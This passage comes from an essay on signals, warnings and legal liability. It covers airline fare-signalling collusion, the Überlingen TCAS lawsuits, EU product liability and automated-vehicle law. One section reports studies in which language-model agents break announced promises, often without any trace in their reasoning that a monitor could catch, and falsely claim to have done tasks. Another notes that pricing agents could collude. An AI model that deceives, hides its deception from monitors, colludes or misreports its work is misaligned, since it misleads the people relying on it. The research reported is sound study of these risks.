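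The department identified more than 50 such agreements. Its economic expert estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million on 29 of the 400 routes it affected. The airlines settled without going to trial or admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them for ten years from sharing planned fares through the system, with exceptions such as advertising the end of a sale directly to consumers.

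Farrell and Rabin point out that an invitation to collude is not self-signaling, because a company gains from its rival's restraint whether or not it plans to show restraint itself. But the airlines could check one another's filings every working day and retaliate, which made nonbinding talk more useful.

The effect of a message also depends on who else receives it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience can make a speaker either more or less honest with the first. A car that broadcasts its plan cannot tell one neighbour that it will yield and another that it won't. But an agent may hide a fault from its client if competitors would hear the same message. Rival airlines had software to find patterns in the filings, while travel agents' systems showed one route at a time and no footnote codes.

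Companies that let AI agents set prices could recreate this problem by having the agents publish their pricing plans. Drone flight plans are less risky because they contain no prices, but delivery companies could still use them to divide up a city.

### Whether language-model agents keep their promises

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its actual choice. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, with rates from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

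These models had not chosen their announcements and had been told to maximise their own outcome. They broke their word 73% of the time when they could gain by it without hurting the group, compared with 38% when the gain came at the group's expense. Most models usually gave no sign in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise, so a monitor that looks for stated deception would miss many cases.

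In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents wrote their own announcements over ten rounds. How often they broke them depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the restaurant game but only 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all its announcements in the effort game but broke 61.9% in a game where someone has to make a sacrifice for the others.

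Farrell and Rabin's tests help explain the difference. A diner benefits when others order cheap dishes, even if it plans to order the expensive one. In the effort game, an agent that plans to do little gains nothing by persuading others to work hard, because its own effort limits the reward.

Breaking a promise sometimes helped the group. Llama-4-Maverick agents often announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off. Agents could also be honest without cooperating. When Claude and GPT agents played together, they soon announced truthfully that they would order the expensive dish, and they kept ordering it.

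Mixing models created a different risk. When one Llama agent was grouped with four Claude agents, it tended to act on their promises to order cheaply, which they did not keep. The Llama agent earned an average of 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems, but this result is a reason to test models together before relying on their announcements.

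An agent can also make a false promise when it has nothing to gain. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests, such as to remind a user to pay rent the next morning. With no tools and no information about when they would run again, four small open-weight models promised something they could not do, or claimed to have done it, in 45.9% of responses. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, but that model also judged the responses.

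Telling the small models what they could and could not do nearly halved these failures when no suitable tool existed. It made no difference when they had a scheduler, because they still promised reminders without setting them. Software can catch such false promises before they reach anyone by checking whether the agent has a tool that can do what it promised and has used that tool.

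## Who is liable when a signal is wrong, missing or ignored

Penalties for silence or false promises change a sender's behaviour only if someone can enforce them against it. Who is liable depends partly on whether the signal was wrong, missing or ignored.

| What happened | Who might be liable | Legal ground | Main difficulty for the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm makes a car brake, and the car behind hits it | The maker of either car's software; the driver behind; a forger | Defective product; negligence; deliberate harm | The driver behind should have kept a safe distance, and nobody may find the forger |
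| A car breaks down and sends no warning | Its maker; its driver | Defective product; failure to mark an obstacle | Most cars have no V2X radio, and few laws require one |
| A true warning arrives, but the car does not slow down | The receiving driver; the maker of the receiving car | Negligence; defective product | Proving that the warning arrived and was clear |
| A warning is lost or altered on the way | The operator of the roadside unit or network; a receiver that skipped its checks | Breach of contract; negligence | Radio links rarely guarantee delivery, and contracts often limit liability |

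In negligence law, false statements generally lead to liability more readily than silence does. In English and American law, a bystander usually has no duty to warn a stranger, so a driver who passes black ice and reports nothing is probably not liable. Someone who creates a danger often has a duty to warn, even if they created it innocently. A driver whose own car blocks the lane is more likely to be liable for failing to warn others than a driver who merely saw the car there.

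### The Überlingen lawsuits

The fullest set of rulings on an ignored signal followed the 2002 collision over Überlingen, in which the Tupolev's crew descended despite a TCAS instruction to climb. Courts in Switzerland, Germany and Spain each held different parties responsible.

Swiss prosecutors charged eight employees of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, with negligent manslaughter. SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022) reports that a court near Zurich convicted four of them in September 2007. Three managers received suspended one-year prison sentences, and the leader of that night's maintenance project received a suspended fine. The court acquitted the other four, partly because controllers commonly worked alone when traffic was light. The controller on duty never stood trial. A man whose wife and children had died in the crash killed him in 2004.

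In July 2006, a court in Constance held the German state responsible for the 2002 mid-air collision. Germany had let Skyguide control that part of its airspace but had never validly transferred the task to Switzerland, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006). A government that delegates control of its airspace may therefore still have to pay for the contractor's mistakes.

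The lawsuit against the makers of TCAS began in the United States in 2004. A federal court in New Jersey sent it to Spain, which was only the Tupolev's destination. Spain had the weakest connection to the case of any country involved, according to *Accidentes aéreos y forum non conveniens* (Hernández Rodríguez, 2012). The families of 30 victims then sued two American companies, Honeywell and ACSS, in Barcelona. They alleged that TCAS should have reversed its advisories, that its software had a known flaw, and that its pilot's guide did not make clear that an advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction.

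| Ruling | Defects found | Who caused the collision | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona court, 2010 | The pilot's guide | Control centre 60%, pilot 20%, makers 20% | About $10.5 million |
| Court of appeal, 2012 | The guide, the design and the manufacture | The makers alone | $66.5 million |
| Supreme Court, 2015 | The guide and the manufacture | The makers and the control centre | ACSS's payments halved |

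*The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012) provides the totals for 2010 and 2012. In the final judgment, *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015), the Tribunal Supremo did not blame the crew, although BFU investigators had counted the crew's decision among the causes. The controller had spoken before the advisory appeared and seemed to understand the situation. He also gave the wrong position for the other aircraft, so the crew could have believed he was directing them away from a third aircraft that TCAS had not detected.

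The court instead blamed the TCAS makers' guide. Conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS were foreseeable, and the guide had shaped the airline's manual. On this reasoning, a company that sells a warning system can be liable when someone ignores a true warning, if the company did not make clear how much authority the warning has.

Honeywell and ACSS also argued that TCAS had not created the danger, so at worst it had been useless. The Tribunal Supremo rejected this, comparing TCAS to airbags and fire protection systems, which are defective if a fault stops them from preventing the harm they exist to prevent.

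The two companies owed different amounts because the court applied the law of each one's home state. In a typical case, the court of appeal had awarded a victim's family $3 million, half from each company. Arizona law divides damages by share of fault, even when some of those at fault are not in the lawsuit. The Supreme Court judged Skyguide's failings about as serious as those of the equipment, so it cut ACSS's half to $750,000. Under New Jersey law, Honeywell could not share the blame with a company the families had not sued in the same case, so it still owed $1.5 million unless the family had already settled with it.

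### What became of the certification defence

The makers argued that they had built TCAS exactly as the FAA required. A proposal to correct the reversal logic had existed since 2000, but the FAA did not approve an improved version until April 2009. The Tribunal Supremo accepted this defence for the design. TCAS units from different makers have to coordinate, so no company could change the approved algorithm on its own.

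The defence did not cover the guide or the manufacturing defect, so both companies remained liable. The finding of a manufacturing defect is the least convincing part of the case. The court of appeal had found that TCAS processed altitude data too slowly and so missed a chance to reverse the advisories in the last 23 seconds. But the aircraft were probably too close in height to meet version 7.0's condition for a reversal. The Supreme Court let this factual finding stand because its task was to review only the law.

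Few makers of signalling systems could use the same defence. Emanuilov notes in *Autonomous Systems in Aviation* that courts in several European countries, including Germany, France and Spain, do not apply it to voluntary standards or minimum requirements. For example, the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's rules for breakdown warnings between cars are an industry standard. The European Commission's version might have been binding, but member states blocked it. The consortium's rules can delay a warning by 30 seconds, and a carmaker sued over a crash in that time would probably have to defend the delay on its merits.

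Even when the defence succeeds, it can leave nobody liable for a bad rule. Schebesta (2017), in *Risk Regulation Through Liability Allocation*, argues that standard-setters and certifiers choose the design but cannot be held liable for it. Emanuilov thinks this goes slightly too far, because people can sue a state over its mandatory rules, but he expects such claims to be difficult.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

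The EU has rewritten its product liability law for software and connected devices. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Products sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will apply on the same roads for years. According to the legal information service Lexis+, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025, which left the new directive as the main EU benchmark.

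An injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless, only that a defect caused the harm. Several provisions of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) matter for signals:

- Software is a product, but information is not. A false hazard message might count as mere information, so a claimant would do better to blame the software that produced it.
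- A connected service counts as part of the product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the maker controls it. The directive's examples include the traffic data for a navigation system.
- Internet access does not count as part of the product. But a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its connection may be defective.
- Courts must consider whether a product designed to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so.
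- A maker remains fully liable for a defective product even if someone else's act, such as a forged message, contributed to the harm. An injured person's own negligence can reduce the payment, so a driver who ignored a clear warning might receive less.

Makers also cannot use contract terms to avoid liability to injured people, or make an unsafe product safe by attaching warnings. For example, a car's daily broadcast that its brakes may fail does not excuse its maker.

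The rules on evidence may matter even more. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. The same presumption applies if the product lacks a log that the law requires. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that one was likely. In each case, the maker can try to prove that the product was not defective.

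The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. It excludes purely financial losses and property used only for business, and companies cannot claim for their own losses. A family whose car crashes because of a false alarm could claim under the directive, but a driver who only arrives late could not.

### Automated vehicles in Britain, Germany and the United States

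Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then seek the money from whoever was at fault. The victim therefore doesn't have to work out whether a warning was false, missing, ignored or lost.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives one kind of failure signal a direct legal effect. While a car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally not responsible for how it drives. If the car issues a "transition demand", that person must take over within a set time, after which this protection ends. The act also makes it a crime for the companies responsible for self-driving cars to give regulators false safety information or, in certain cases, to withhold safety information from them. The government planned to bring the system fully into operation in the second half of 2027.

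In Germany, a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for the harm it causes regardless of fault, with few exceptions. A 2021 law also requires driverless vehicles to report any impairment at once to a human technical supervisor, who must assess the report and take any action needed for safety. If the radio link to the supervisor fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state.

American states differ on who counts as the driver of an automated car, and injured people mostly rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. States also divide damages differently, as the bills for Honeywell and ACSS show. California has created one clear duty to heed a message. Since July 2026, emergency officials there can order an operator to keep its driverless cars out of an area, and the operator must pass the order on to its fleet within two minutes.

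The British and German duties are mostly to inform an occupant, a supervisor or a regulator. Neither country generally requires an automated car to warn other road users of its failures, even though they may be most at risk without a warning.

### Agents, licences and contracts

Courts have settled little about signals between software agents. The closest well-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a company will find it hard to disown what its agent reports.

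The developers of the A2A protocol are unlikely to have to pay damages. They publish it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which offers the software "as is" and excludes contributors' liability as far as the law allows. The EU directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds this software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software.

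Most losses between agents are financial, so the directive doesn't cover them and liability depends on contracts. Suppose the flight agent in the Helsinki example costs €2 per booking, and its contract caps damages at that fee. If the agent doesn't report a failure and the client wastes €150 on a hotel room, the client can recover at most €2. The contract could instead require the agent to report a failure within one minute of detecting it, and make its owner pay for any dependent bookings made after that minute. This would encourage prompt reports without making the owner liable for failures the agent could not detect.

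The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, covers some altered messages. If two companies agree to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that company can refuse to be bound by an altered message that the other would have caught by following the procedure. An agent that skips an agreed signature check may therefore leave its owner to bear the loss.

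### Silencing senders or flooding the channel

Liability could make senders too cautious or not cautious enough. If an unannounced failure does a thousand times as much harm as a needless warning, a sender that pays in full for both should warn once the chance of failure reaches about 0.1%. Gaps in the law raise or lower that threshold.

| What the sender pays for | It warns if the chance of failure exceeds |
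|---|---|
| All harm from false alarms and from silence | 0.1% |
| A tenth of the harm from false alarms, all the harm from silence | 0.01% |
| All the harm from false alarms, a tenth of the harm from silence | 1% |

There is a good case that liability will lead agents to send too many warnings. False alarms mostly do a little harm to many people, such as an eight-second delay or some lost trust, which is too little for anyone to sue over. A failure to warn can kill someone, and the victim's family will probably sue, so a cautious lawyer would tell the sender to announce everything.

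Makers have a reason to keep their agents silent, because a signed false alarm identifies its sender, at least to the certificate authorities, while silence may leave no trace. They may also worry that claimants will use their warnings against them. Emanuilov describes a European case in which people sued Boston Scientific, a maker of heart devices, over possible defects that its own safety alerts had disclosed. He warns that companies may stop sharing information about risks they consider small.

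The new directive addresses part of this fear. A recall or similar safety measure is relevant evidence, but it does not by itself create a presumption that the product is defective. Nor does issuing an update by itself show that the earlier version was defective.

For cars, missing signals are the more immediate danger, because a maker can avoid both kinds of liability by not fitting a V2X radio. The Überlingen ruling shows that a company selling a safety system can be liable when the system fails, but under the directive a car is not defective merely because a better one exists. Courts may decide that the public is entitled to expect a radio as they become common, but that does not encourage any maker to be among the first to install them.

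### Safe harbours, mandatory triggers and logs

A safe harbour protects a sender from liability if the sender meets certain conditions. The United States created one in 1998, when companies feared that admitting their computers might fail in the year 2000 would invite lawsuits. The law generally stopped claimants from using a company's readiness disclosures as proof against it. It also protected companies from liability for inaccurate statements, unless they knew the statements were false, meant to deceive or acted recklessly.

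A similar rule could protect honest failure signals sent by cars or agents. It should cover the signal but not the failure, or a company could escape liability for bad brakes by announcing them. It should also limit protection for careless false alarms. For example, a sender whose warnings are wrong 99% of the time could lose protection if it has done nothing to improve them.

If the law makes certain events mandatory triggers, for example by requiring a message whenever airbags fire, a maker has no reason to calculate whether silence would be cheaper. Such triggers suit events that a sensor can detect, but not a language model's doubts about its own answer. Precise triggers might also give makers the defence that succeeded in the Überlingen case, so a badly chosen trigger could leave victims without compensation until regulators changed it.

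Logs are useful whichever rule applies, but both sides need to keep them. If the sender's log shows a warning and the receiver's does not, the message was probably lost on the way. If both logs show it, the question is why the receiver did not act. The sender's log alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. German law already requires keepers of driverless vehicles to store data on the radio connection and on commands and information received from outside.

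Storage is not a serious obstacle. A car that receives ten messages a second from each of 50 others, at 300 bytes each, collects 540 megabytes an hour. If it keeps only the last five minutes and saves them after a crash or hard braking, it needs 45 megabytes. Deleting the rest also protects other drivers' privacy, because a permanent record of signed messages would show where nearby cars had been.

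A software agent's log should include what the agent detected and when, as well as the messages it sent. Otherwise, an agent that discovered a wrong booking and stayed silent would look the same as one that never noticed. An agent's owner may be reluctant to keep such a record, since it could prove the claim against them. A contract could therefore treat a missing log as proof that the agent detected the error, much as the EU directive presumes a defect when a legally required log is missing.
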